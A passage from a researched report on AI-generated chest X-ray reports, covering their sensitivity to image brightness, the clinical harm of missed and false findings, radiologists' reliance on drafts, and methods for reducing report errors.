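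All four systems were weak even before the images were changed, which limits what the losses can show. The changes in brightness were also large. If the software caps values at pure white, multiplying by 2.2 turns everything above 0.45 (on a scale from 0 to 1) white, so the heart and ribs become indistinguishable. Darkening by 0.3 removes far less information because it preserves the order of the pixels from dark to light and most of the differences between them.

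Yet the lowest settings changed the encoders' output substantially. Mansur and colleagues measured the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors for the original and altered films point in the same direction. At the lowest factors in the brightness and contrast tests, it fell to as little as 0.39 for CheXWorld and 0.41 for X-WIN, even though the AUC was worst at the highest factors. An altered film can evidently keep most of its information and still produce vectors unlike those from unaltered films. The language model in a report generator is trained on vectors from films with ordinary brightness and contrast, so its response to unfamiliar vectors is hard to predict.

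Training the small network on altered films as well as clean ones sometimes helped. The AUC for CheXWorld rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on high-contrast films, but the AUC for RadJEPA stayed at 0.53 on lightened films. RadJEPA's output for lightened films may have lost the necessary information, in which case no language model could recover it.

*CheXphoto* (2020) changed the contrast and then the brightness of 10,507 X-rays by factors of 1.1 or 0.83, and a physician checked that the images were still good enough for diagnosis. The paper warned that even changes too slight for a person to see might mislead a classifier.

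Shin and colleagues tested a much larger change in 2023. At a gamma of 5.0, the AUC ranged from 0.565, which is close to guessing, to 0.821, which is fairly useful, depending only on the preprocessing method. This gamma is extreme enough to remove most of the contrast between healthy lung and a faint opacity. If their values are 0.25 and 0.35, raising both to the fifth power gives about 0.001 and 0.005, just one grey level apart in an 8-bit image.

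Lotter's 2024 study linked acquisition and window settings to underdiagnosis by models that read chest X-rays. A model could therefore miss more disease in some groups of patients than in others, partly because of how hospitals take and process the images.

### Why a stable classifier can feed an unstable report

A classifier's findings for individual patients can change with image darkness even when its AUC stays the same. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a report has to state each finding as present or absent. If darkening lowered every score for pleural effusion by 30%, the order and the AUC would not change, but any patient whose score dropped below a fixed threshold would now be reported as having no effusion.

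| Patient | Effusion | Score, original film | Score, darkened film |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C | Yes | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| D | No | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| E | No | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The patients are ranked in the same order in both columns, and the AUC is 1 each time. But greedy decoding uses a cut-off of one half, so the model reports three effusions on the original films and only one on the darkened films. Lightening the films could have the reverse effect and push patients D and E over the cut-off. Findings with a probability near one half are most likely to change. The same shift would not change the report for a large effusion at 0.95 or a clear lung at 0.02.

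A change in one finding can also change others. In the earlier example, the model gave pulmonary oedema a probability of 20% from the image alone, but 60% after writing "cardiomegaly". Suppose it gives an enlarged heart a probability of 55% on the original film and 45% on the darkened one. On the original, it writes "cardiomegaly" and then "oedema". On the darkened film, it writes that the heart is normal, which lowers the probability of oedema below 20%, and it reports no oedema. The report loses both findings, although the evidence about the lungs is the same. A classifier that scores each disease separately would have changed only its result for the heart.

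The wording can also change. "Small effusion" may become "moderate effusion", a difference that a classifier with a single label for effusion can't capture. A system that retrieves existing reports could change even more abruptly, because a slight shift in the image's vector can make a different report the closest match. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which describes a model that matches X-rays with reports, includes brightness and contrast shifts among its tests to mimic differences in scanner calibration.

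Reports can also be more stable than a classifier's scores. A generator with a strong language prior may write "no pneumothorax" for both the original and the darkened film because it hardly uses the image at that point. A system that gave every film the same normal report would never change its findings. A low rate of changed findings is therefore reassuring only if the model also reports the right findings on the original films.

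## What harm can the errors do, and do radiologists catch them?

An error in a generated report harms a patient only if the radiologist leaves it in and a doctor then relies on it. The danger depends on what the error is, how ill the patient is, and how carefully people check machine-written text.

### From a wrong sentence to the wrong treatment

A missed pneumothorax can become an emergency. If air keeps leaking into the pleural space and can't escape, pressure builds up and squeezes the heart and the large veins, a condition called tension pneumothorax. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, say that emergency departments often miss pneumothorax and warn that a missed case can progress rapidly to tension pneumothorax.

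Software misses small pneumothoraces more often than large ones. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) tested a detection program on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, using CT as the reference standard. The program found 97.4% of pneumothoraces in which the gap between lung and chest wall was wider than 35 mm, and 44.9% of the smaller ones. A small pneumothorax often heals without treatment, but a ventilator can force more air through the leak, and patients who are X-rayed lying down often need a ventilator.

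Fluid in the lungs makes a patient breathless, so the treating doctor has other reasons to suspect it. Early lung cancer often causes no symptoms, so the report may be the only chance to find it. If the report misses a cancerous nodule and describes clear lungs, nobody orders a CT scan, and the tumour can grow until the patient has another X-ray or falls ill.

False findings can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. A doctor who reads "small pneumothorax" will probably order another film or a CT scan. If the patient is unstable, the doctor may put in a chest drain, which can injure the lung. A false nodule can lead to months of follow-up scans or a biopsy. Plesner, whose 2023 study compared detection software with radiologists, told Health Imaging that too many false positives would mean unnecessary imaging, more radiation exposure and higher costs. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in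 *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage programs can also slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

Unsupported statements can also do harm. If a report on a patient's first film says "no significant change", a doctor may mistake a new opacity for an old scar and put off investigating it.

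### A pneumothorax on the wrong side

In one documented case, a false finding led to extra tests. RT Medical summarises a report in the journal *Emergency Radiology* by Fulvio Cacciapuoti, a cardiologist at Antonio Cardarelli Hospital in Italy, and colleagues. An 81-year-old man had a pacemaker implanted on his left side without complications. On the routine X-ray afterwards, a program wrongly marked a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung. The doctors disagreed with the program, but they ordered more imaging and examined him again as a precaution.

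The program was a detection algorithm that marks suspicious areas on the image, not a report generator, and it had no information about the operation. Pneumothorax follows about 1% to 2% of pacemaker implantations. It happens when the needle that enters the vein under the collarbone also punctures the pleura, so it nearly always appears on the side of the implant. A radiologist who knew about the operation would look hardest at the top of the left lung. Skin folds in an elderly patient who is half lying down can also look like the edge of a collapsed lung.

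The doctors still couldn't ignore the mark. Lo and Chen (2022), in *A rare complication after the implantation of a cardiac implantable electronic device*, describe a patient who did have a pneumothorax on the opposite side, and note that the first X-ray may not show it. Ruling out an unlikely but dangerous finding usually takes one more scan, so doctors often order it even when they think the machine is wrong.

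A single case can't show how often this happens, and journals are more likely to publish striking failures than routine successes. Evidence from whole departments is mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest triage cuts referrals without raising CT use* (2026) describes a Spanish regional hospital that compared its emergency chest imaging before and after introducing a detection system. Referrals to specialists fell and CT use didn't rise. In an online simulation with emergency physicians, Cırıl and colleagues found that pneumothorax alerts changed which patients the physicians sent for CT but didn't reduce overall CT use. Both studies concern detection programs, and the Spanish hospital's before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes there.

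### Radiologists working from drafts

A 2023 study of Google's Flamingo-CXR by Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, provides the most detailed comparison of errors in generated and original reports. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2025. Sixteen radiologists in India checked reports on 554 cases from MIMIC-CXR and an Indian hospital group. Two radiologists checked each report against the image without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They marked every passage they disagreed with and said whether the error could harm the patient or change a clinical decision.

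| Films | Errors per Flamingo-CXR report (clinically significant) | Errors per original report (clinically significant) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, abnormal | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.10) |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| India, normal | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.08) |

The generated reports had nearly three times as many clinically significant errors as the originals on the abnormal Boston films, but slightly fewer on the Indian films. The Boston reports are longer and less formulaic, which makes them harder to imitate. Flamingo-CXR also received only one film, at reduced resolution.

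The model and the radiologists mostly made significant errors on different patients. The errors didn't overlap in 73% of the Boston cases with a significant error and 79% of the Indian ones. Sometimes only the original report was wrong (17% in Boston and 40% in India). The model tended to leave out mild findings, such as a small effusion, and to miscount pacemaker leads. The small overlap is encouraging because a radiologist and a model could correct each other's errors. But these radiologists had never seen the model's draft, and seeing it may change what a radiologist notices.

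Tanno and colleagues then applied the checkers' corrections to the generated reports that had received at least one, and asked other radiologists to compare the results with the original reports written by radiologists. For the Indian films, at least one of two readers rated the corrected report as good as the original or better in 80% of cases, up from 63% before correction. For the Boston films, the share rose from 54% to 66%, and both readers still preferred the original in the other 34%.

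Some corrections were clumsy, for instance when a checker replaced a whole sentence with "Cardiomegaly". Readers also disagree with one another about any report. The researchers add that a clinician working with AI may sometimes write a worse report than one working alone, by either trusting the AI too much or being too critical of it. Their experiment can't measure excessive trust well, because the checkers were told to look for errors, didn't know that a machine had written some of the reports, and had no queue of waiting patients.

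### Faster reading and more similar readers

A 2025 study in *Radiology* by Hong's team comes closer to ordinary reading. According to HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025), five radiologists read 758 public films in two sessions, one with generated drafts and one without. With the drafts, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. On a subset of 258 films, sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions and from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the middle of the chest).

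The drafts also made the five readers' results more similar. Without drafts, their sensitivity ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% and their specificity from 84.9% to 93.4%. With drafts, sensitivity ranged from 71.1% to 80.8% and specificity from 85.2% to 87.3%. The least sensitive reader gained at least 16.9 percentage points. But the reader with the highest specificity lost at least six, so that reader's false-positive rate rose from 6.6% to at least 12.7%. The simplest explanation is that some readers accepted findings from the drafts that they would not have reported themselves, including wrong ones. The November 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

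*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* covers radiologists' use of AI drafts on real patients at Northwestern's 12 hospitals near Chicago from November 2023 to April 2024. The model drafted each report from the new X-ray, the reason for it and one earlier examination. The researchers compared 11,980 examinations read with drafts, 82% of them of the chest, with an equal number that the same radiologists had read before they started using the model. The average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, but didn't change for a control group of radiologists who never used the drafts.

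For chest films, the radiologists changed, added or deleted about three words for every ten in the draft, although many of those edits may have been stylistic. Blinded colleagues reviewed 800 reports, half of them written with drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added a correction to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers checked only 200 chest reports from draft-assisted readings and 200 from earlier ones. If they had found serious errors in 16 of the assisted reports and 10 of the earlier ones, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The count of later corrections covers more reports but includes only errors that someone noticed. About 0.13% of reports were later corrected, whereas blinded readers at the Mayo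 Clinic found critical errors in 1.2% to 3.0% of original reports. Northwestern also didn't randomly assign radiologists to use drafts.

Less experienced readers may gain more. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues tested Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model that runs on a laptop, on 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For every patient, one junior radiologist wrote a report with a draft from the model and another wrote one without. Experts gave the reports written with drafts a higher average quality score (4.36 against 4.12), and writing them took 18.3% less time. The scores also varied less (standard deviation 0.50 against 0.80), which suggests that drafts helped mostly by preventing poor reports. A senior radiologist corrected every report before the hospital issued it, a safeguard that many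 hospitals couldn't afford.

### Aidoc's study of First Read

The largest comparison comes from Aidoc, which sells First Read, the product being tested. On 30 November 2026, the company released what it calls preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent specialists graded the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. Imaging Technology News gives the CT and chest X-ray results separately.

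| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |

For chest X-rays, this amounts to 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 reports, a relative reduction of 31%. Aidoc's reported 45% reduction applies only to CT. Blinding protects against reviewers who favour the product, but it doesn't make the two groups of cases alike. If the radiologists who used First Read were more experienced or read easier films, they would have had fewer discrepancies anyway. The result is promising, but it is the kind a company has most reason to publish, and there seems to be no published paper that would let outsiders check whether the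 groups were comparable.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Average quality can improve even if radiologists overlook particular errors in drafts. The direct test would be to plant errors in draft reports and count how many the radiologists leave in. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on chest X-ray reports, so the best evidence comes from studies of programs that mark images.

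A false finding is relatively easy to check. If the draft says "nodule in the right upper lobe", the radiologist can look there and decide. An omission is harder to catch because the radiologist has to search the whole film, which is the work the draft was supposed to shorten. A fluent draft that covers the heart, lungs and pleura in the usual order but omits a nodule reads exactly like the normal report of a patient who has none. A sentence such as "No pneumothorax" at least names something to check, but radiologists read it so often that they may pass over it.

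Radiologists spend less time on films where software has found nothing. In a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays described in the November 2026 review, reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds on films that the AI had marked as normal, but stayed at about 18.5 seconds on films with a detected abnormality. Most of the films marked as normal presumably were normal, so the time saved was mostly a real benefit. But that group also included every abnormal film on which the AI had found nothing.

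The clearest measurement comes from breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in *Radiology* led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity dropped by 32 percentage points. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they fixated less often on the area with the cancer.

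A drop of that size could cancel out the benefit of a draft. Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 20% of small pneumothoraces. When the draft correctly mentions one, the radiologist misses only 5%. When the draft says there is none, the radiologist misses 52%, which is the original 20% plus the 32 points from the breast-screening study. If m is the share of pneumothoraces that the draft misses, the share missing from the final report is

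m × 0.52 + (1 − m) × 0.05

| Pneumothoraces missed by the draft | Pneumothoraces missing from the final report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 43% |

The draft helps only if it misses fewer than about 32% of the cases. Of the five models in the Seoul study, only AIRead missed less than that share of the pneumothoraces. The numbers in this example are assumptions, and chest radiologists may be less easily misled than readers of mammograms. But the example shows that a radiologist's check doesn't automatically make a weak model safe, because the radiologist could miss more abnormalities with its draft than they would without one.

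The evidence on false findings is less consistent. In a 2024 study described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, radiologists and other physicians tended to rely too much on AI advice when it pointed to a specific area of an X-ray. But all the readers in an earlier study of a detection algorithm, described by Radiology Business, were able to reject its false detections, and specificity didn't change significantly. In Hong's study, specificity clearly fell with drafts for at least one of the five radiologists. How often people accept a false finding probably depends on how plausible it looks and how much they already trust the system.

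Radiologists at Northwestern evidently found abnormalities that the model missed. The model's alert system missed nine of the 33 unexpected pneumothoraces that met the study's criteria and led a radiologist to call the treating team. In eight of the nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the generated report said there was no significant one. But the study used the radiologists' final reports as the standard of truth, so these figures leave out any pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed.

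### Should a model read films alone?

Radiologists sometimes overlook errors in drafts, and checking a draft takes time, so some of them ask whether simple films need a radiologist. RSNA reported on a debate about this at its 2025 meeting. Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at Penn Medicine, argued that current models are not accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough to read chest X-rays unsupervised. Saurabh Jha, of the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them no longer requires a medical degree or training in radiology. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

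Jha's argument is strongest when a CT scan will follow anyway. It is weaker when the X-ray itself prompts someone to act, as at Northwestern, where 33 X-rays in under three months led a radiologist to call the treating team about an unexpected pneumothorax.

The harms of using a machine also need to be compared with those of the alternative. Bai and colleagues cite 1.9 radiologists per million people in low-income countries, compared with 97.9 in high-income ones. Where no radiologist would see the film, the fair comparison is with a nurse or general doctor reading it alone. Waiting for a report is also harmful. Aidoc (2026) cites a study by the Neiman Health Policy Institute in which the time to report outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Aidoc sells a remedy for this delay, but the delay is still a real harm of insisting that a radiologist read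 everything.

A more limited proposal is to let software report only the films it classifies as normal. The Flamingo-CXR results offer some support, since its reports on normal Indian films averaged 0.01 clinically significant errors, against 0.08 in the original reports. But those films were selected as normal in advance. In practice, the software would have to identify normal films itself, and any film with an abnormality it missed would get a normal report that no radiologist had checked.

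RSNA publicised a 2024 study that tested this kind of sorting on 1,961 chest X-rays. The researchers varied how sensitive the software was to anything remarkable and measured how many unremarkable films it could still identify. A radiologist graded the missed findings as critical, significant or insignificant without knowing whether the software or the original report had missed them. Since 37.2% of the films were unremarkable, perfect sorting would still have left radiologists with nearly two-thirds of them to read. At a screening clinic with mostly healthy patients, the software could take over a much larger share.

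Hong told RSNA that she considers AI a strong co-pilot but "a weak soloist". Before letting a model sign reports, she would require zero hallucination, consistent findings and a clear legal framework. She added that a model can't take legal responsibility for a missed finding. Zero hallucination is a stricter standard than the one radiologists are held to, since their own reports also contain wrong statements. Better accuracy is less likely to settle the question of liability, because a hospital needs to know who is responsible even if errors are rare.

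In the United States, the FDA has so far kept to narrower uses. According to RT Medical, the triage programs it has cleared may notify staff and move urgent films up the queue, but may not make the primary diagnosis. First Read, which has a Breakthrough Device Designation but no approval, would draft reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Even if the FDA authorises it as a drafting tool, that won't settle whether a model may issue a report that no radiologist has read.

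### What happened to the patients?

These studies measured reading time, corrections, readers' preferences and agreement between radiologists. None shows whether a radiologist's use of a generated draft affected patients' recovery, complications or deaths. A discrepancy in a report may do no harm if the treating doctor examines the patient and orders a CT scan, but a missed nodule may lead to a death years later that no one connects to the report.

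Saving time doesn't necessarily help patients either. At Northwestern, the model's pneumothorax alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists' calls to the treating team came after a median of 24.5 minutes. The researchers were testing the system silently, so doctors didn't see the alerts. We therefore don't know whether earlier warnings would have led to earlier treatment, or how much attention the 22 false alarms among the 78 alerts would have taken from other patients.

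Reports of actual incidents could help fill this gap. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can reveal kinds of failure that no test anticipated. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of AI-generated reports produced safely, and the network will probably undercount omissions, since hospitals can report only the errors they discover.

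## Which remedies reduce the errors, and at what cost?

Some remedies make a report generator better at distinguishing patients who have a finding from those who don't. Others only make it report the finding more or less often, which lowers one kind of error and raises the other. RadGraph F1 and similar scores can rise in both cases, so a useful test counts missed and false findings separately. Few studies do this, and most rely on automatic metrics rather than radiologists' judgement.

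### Writing one region at a time

Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, studied LLaVA-Rad, a report generator with seven billion parameters. They used 100 films to measure its attention weights, which determine how much each image patch and each earlier word influences the next word. As the report got longer, the weight on the image fell and the weight on the text rose. The researchers argue that this strengthens the language prior, the model's learned tendency to follow common word patterns, and produces errors such as reporting oedema because the heart is enlarged.

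Their method, category-wise contrastive decoding, makes two changes. It writes the report under eight headings, such as lungs, pleura and heart, and starts afresh for each, so "cardiomegaly" under one heading can't make "oedema" more likely under another. The program also computes the probability of each next word twice, once from the whole film and once with the heading's region blacked out. It then picks the word with the highest score:

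score = (1 + α) × log P(word | film) − α × log P(word | film with the region hidden)

Srivastava and colleagues set α to 1, which ranks words by the square of the first probability divided by the second. The formula alone could favour absurd words, so the program considers only words whose probability is above a set fraction of the most likely word's.

Suppose the model gives "oedema" a probability of 0.6 and "no oedema" 0.4 on the whole film. With the lungs hidden, it gives 0.75 and 0.25 because of the enlarged heart alone. Each score is the square of the whole-film probability divided by the probability with the lungs hidden, which is 0.36/0.75 = 0.48 for oedema and 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 for no oedema, so the program writes "no oedema". If hiding the lungs had instead lowered the probability of oedema to 0.3, the scores would be 1.2 and 0.23, and the program would keep the finding.

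The example also shows the drawback. If the 0.6 is well calibrated, six in ten such patients have oedema, and the method misses all of them. Consistent with this, the measured results show higher precision and slightly lower recall, though both are based on automatic labels.

| Test set | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (912 films) | LLaVA-Rad | 65.5% | 63.4% | 62.1% |
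| MIMIC-CXR (912 films) | With the new method | 68.6% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| IU-Xray | LLaVA-Rad | 81.9% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| IU-Xray | With the new method | 89.2% | 82.6% | 83.8% |

On MIMIC-CXR, the method produced fewer false findings, but an increase in missed ones mostly offset this. On IU-Xray, it was a net improvement, raising precision by seven points and lowering recall by about one. Most of the benefit seems to come from the separate headings. Used alone on MIMIC-CXR, they raised RadGraph F1 from 24.1 to 27.3. Contrastive decoding alone raised it only to 24.7 and lowered the label F1 from 62.1% to 60.0%.

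On MIMIC-CXR, the researchers chose which regions to hide using radiologists' eye movements and drawings, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new X-ray. On IU-Xray, they used an automatic detector instead, and the method kept its advantage. The method is slow because it writes eight sections and computes every word twice. In *New AI method curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026), Mingchen Gao, one of the researchers, calls it an exploratory project.

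### Steering the model's internal features

Another approach changes a model's internal numbers while it writes, without changing its parameters. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-expressed the model's internal vector as a combination of at most 64 "features" from a dictionary of 32,768.

The researchers switched off about 500 candidate features per layer, one at a time, and used GREEN to count the errors in reports on 100 validation films. They listed a feature for suppression if switching it off reduced errors and for boosting if errors increased. As the model writes a report, the program sets suppressed features to zero, doubles the boosted ones and adds a fraction of the resulting change to the model's internal vector.

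Steering raised a composite of GREEN, RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and BERTScore from 31.5 to 33.2 for RadVLM (a relative gain of 5.4%), from 33.3 to 35.7 for LLaVA-Rad (7.2%) and from 25.0 to 29.2 for CheXOne (17.0%). But RadVLM made a larger number of significant errors with steering than without it, by GREEN's count on 3,314 films.

| Significant errors | Without steering | With steering | Change |
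|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missed findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or omitted comparisons | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

Steering added 1.7 false findings for every missed finding it recovered. GREEN still rose because recovering a finding adds a match and removes an error, while a false finding only adds an error. If a report has m matches and e errors, recovering one finding and adding k false ones changes its score from m/(m + e) to (m + 1)/(m + e + k). The score rises when k is less than (m + e)/m, which is 1 divided by the original score. A report with RadVLM's average GREEN score of 0.277 could therefore gain three false findings for each recovered one and still score higher.

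Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the extra false findings largely to repeated stock phrases rather than random invention. The same settings worked better on IU-Xray, where missed findings fell by 850 and other errors rose by only 137, for a net reduction of 713. The trade-off also appears in individual features. Of the 500 candidates in one layer of RadVLM, 80 reduced false findings but increased missed ones when switched off individually.

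Steering can also change reports in unintended ways. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) steered MAIRA-2 on 7,906 examinations and had a language model compare the reports before and after. For the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and in no other way. Boosting a feature linked to telephoning urgent results added a pneumothorax and an extra effusion to one report. Boosting another feature, linked to describing findings without comparison, removed the comparisons from a report and left the rest intact.

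### Removing unsupported statements from training reports

Developers can try to prevent unsupported statements by removing them from the training reports. According to Srivastava and colleagues, LLaVA-Rad's developers had GPT-4 remove comparisons and references to earlier examinations from the training reports. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues likewise used reports without references to earlier studies. Without steering, RadVLM made 194 false comparisons in 3,314 reports, 1.3% of its significant errors. This low rate is encouraging, but we can't tell how much of it is due to cleaning without an otherwise identical model trained on uncleaned reports.

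A drawback of training a model without comparisons is that it doesn't learn to describe change, even when a hospital can supply the earlier film. Comparisons also have to be removed from the text that the model receives in use. When Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, gave LLaVA-Med a single frontal film with the "comparison" section of the original report, which often mentions earlier examinations, the F1 for pleural effusion fell from 54.2 to 41.8.

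A model can still add unsupported details when its input is restricted. CheXTR's language model writes from a list of predicted findings, but in one example from Seibold and colleagues, it called two findings unchanged and gave a distance for the tip of a breathing tube, though the list contained no distance.

### A second opinion from a classifier

A classifier scores every finding on its list, so it can catch an abnormality that the draft leaves out. Udomlapsakul and colleagues compared their generator's drafts with the findings of X-Raydar, a classifier trained on 1.8 million chest X-rays. For example, if X-Raydar detected an enlarged heart and the draft said "no cardiomegaly", the language model Llama 3 corrected the draft. This step raised RadGraph F1 from 23.1 to 24.6. The study does not report separate counts of recovered and newly added findings, and no radiologist judged the corrected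 reports.

The rule targets only false negatives, so every false alarm from the classifier can become a false finding in the report. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an effusion and the draft reports 50 of them, with no false ones. A classifier that finds 80% of effusions and raises a false alarm in 10% of other patients would add 40 of the 50 missed effusions and 90 false ones. It would probably add fewer than 40 of the missed effusions, because those too faint for the generator to detect are often hard for the classifier to detect too.

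CCD, a method proposed by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, adds a classifier's labels to the prompt to reduce missed findings, then uses the classifier's probabilities to make unsupported findings less likely as the model writes. The model needs no retraining. CCD raised RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR by up to 17% in relative terms, but that score doesn't show whether missed and unsupported findings both fell.

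### Training that gives missed findings more weight

In SURE-Med, larger training penalties for rare abnormalities helped to recover missed findings with little loss of precision, according to automatic labels. The effect of such extra weight depends on where it is applied. Lee and colleagues trained a chest CT report generator to answer yes or no for each finding before writing, and tested the parts of their method separately. The yes-or-no answers alone raised precision but lowered recall. Extra weight on the names of findings in ordinary text raised recall but lowered precision, and the average F1 hardly changed (−0.003). Extra weight on the "yes" answers improved both precision and recall and raised F1 by 0.051. A developer could use the same approach to give an urgent finding, such as pneumothorax, more weight than an enlarged heart.

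Weighting can't correct training reports that leave out findings. When radiologists reread CheXpert films for *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, they found an effusion on 16 of the 81 films whose reports didn't mention one. The proposed method, PU-DPO, takes a report written by the model and makes two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. It then trains the model to prefer the right version, with the loss

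π × A + B − π × C

Here π is the share of patients who have the finding. A is the average penalty for failing to prefer the mention, calculated on films whose reports name the finding. B is the average penalty for failing to prefer the omission, calculated on all films. Because B wrongly penalizes mentions in patients who have the finding, the method subtracts an estimate of that excess, π × C, where C is the same average penalty as B but calculated only on films whose reports name the finding.

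The correction works only if π is right and the films with a mention resemble those where the radiologist left the finding out. The second condition is doubtful because radiologists tend to omit subtle findings. The researchers reduce this problem by treating, for example, small left effusions as a separate category. They report consistent gains in detection on chest X-ray benchmarks with adjudicated labels, which are a better standard than the original reports. But a model that mentioned findings more often would also detect more of them, so these gains need to be read alongside the number of false findings.

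Training for rare findings can also shift errors between groups of patients. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, found that a training loss designed for rare findings improved the average result on one dataset but changed which sex had the higher miss rate. Lower thresholds for rare findings reduced misses but gave radiologists more films to review.

### Films that are too dark or too light

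The simplest protection against a badly displayed image is to convert every original file in the same way. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, did this with look-up tables, which convert stored pixel values into display values. Differences between manufacturers shrank on every measure of pixel intensity they used. They didn't test whether a report generator made fewer errors on the converted films. Conversion can't restore detail that was clipped by an earlier window setting.

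Developers can also vary the brightness and contrast of training images. This helped one of the image encoders that Mansur and colleagues tested on altered films but not another. Zhu and colleagues' training method for low-quality films barely improved results on the worst ones. Changes to brightness and contrast must be mild, because if darkening hides a faint nodule that the training report still mentions, the model learns to report nodules that aren't visible.

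A third option is to reject poor films before the generator writes a report. Selby and colleagues built the AutoQC pipeline to clean research datasets, not to screen patients' films, but it shows what such a check could do. They used one X-ray from each of 21,862 patients at 39 centres in seven countries. A trainee radiologist labelled the films under a senior radiologist's supervision, so the results depend on their judgement.

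AutoQC caught 34.0% of poor-quality films and correctly passed 96.7% of the others. It mostly missed scratches and dead pixels. When the researchers left out films with those defects, it caught all the remaining poor ones, including films with low contrast, blurring or excessive sharpening. If 50 of 1,000 films were poor, at the overall rates it would reject 17 of them along with 31 good ones. Rejecting those good films is acceptable if a radiologist reads the rejected films without a draft, but not if the hospital has no radiologist.

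The pipeline also removes text and markers, which can distort min-max scaling and darken the lungs. In 0.47% of films, the software painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. AutoQC took about 17 seconds per film on 100 processors and a graphics card.

### Checking the finished draft

A program can also check the finished draft and leave the decision to a person. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) presents RAD-LINTER, a language model that compares a report with an image classifier's scores for nine findings. For example, it flags "no effusion" in a report when the classifier's score for effusion is high.

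The main test consists of 131 groups built from real reports and real scores. Each group combines two reports, one that affirms a finding and one that doesn't, with two sets of scores from other patients, one high and one low for that finding. Two of the four resulting pairs are consistent, so a checker that uses only the report or only the scores gets half of them right.

| Checker | Inconsistent pairs flagged | Consistent pairs flagged by mistake |
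|---|---|---|
| RAD-LINTER | 97.7% | 0.6% |
| Keyword rules | 85.5% | 24.4% |
| The same language model without special training | 85.5% | 80.2% |

RAD-LINTER reads reports clearly better than the keyword rules do, mainly when a report is worded uncertainly or affirms a finding. When a report denied or never mentioned a high-scoring finding, the keyword rules did about as well (98.2% against 97.4%).

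The test doesn't measure how many errors in real reports the checker would catch. Pairs were classed as consistent or not using automatic labels that no clinician checked, and the pairs left out intermediate scores. About three-quarters of the groups concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis, and none concerned pneumothorax. The checker also repeats the classifier's mistakes. In the example with 50 missed effusions, a checker that read every report perfectly would still raise 130 flags, of which 40 would be right. The radiologist could reject the other 90, which an automatic correction wouldn't allow.

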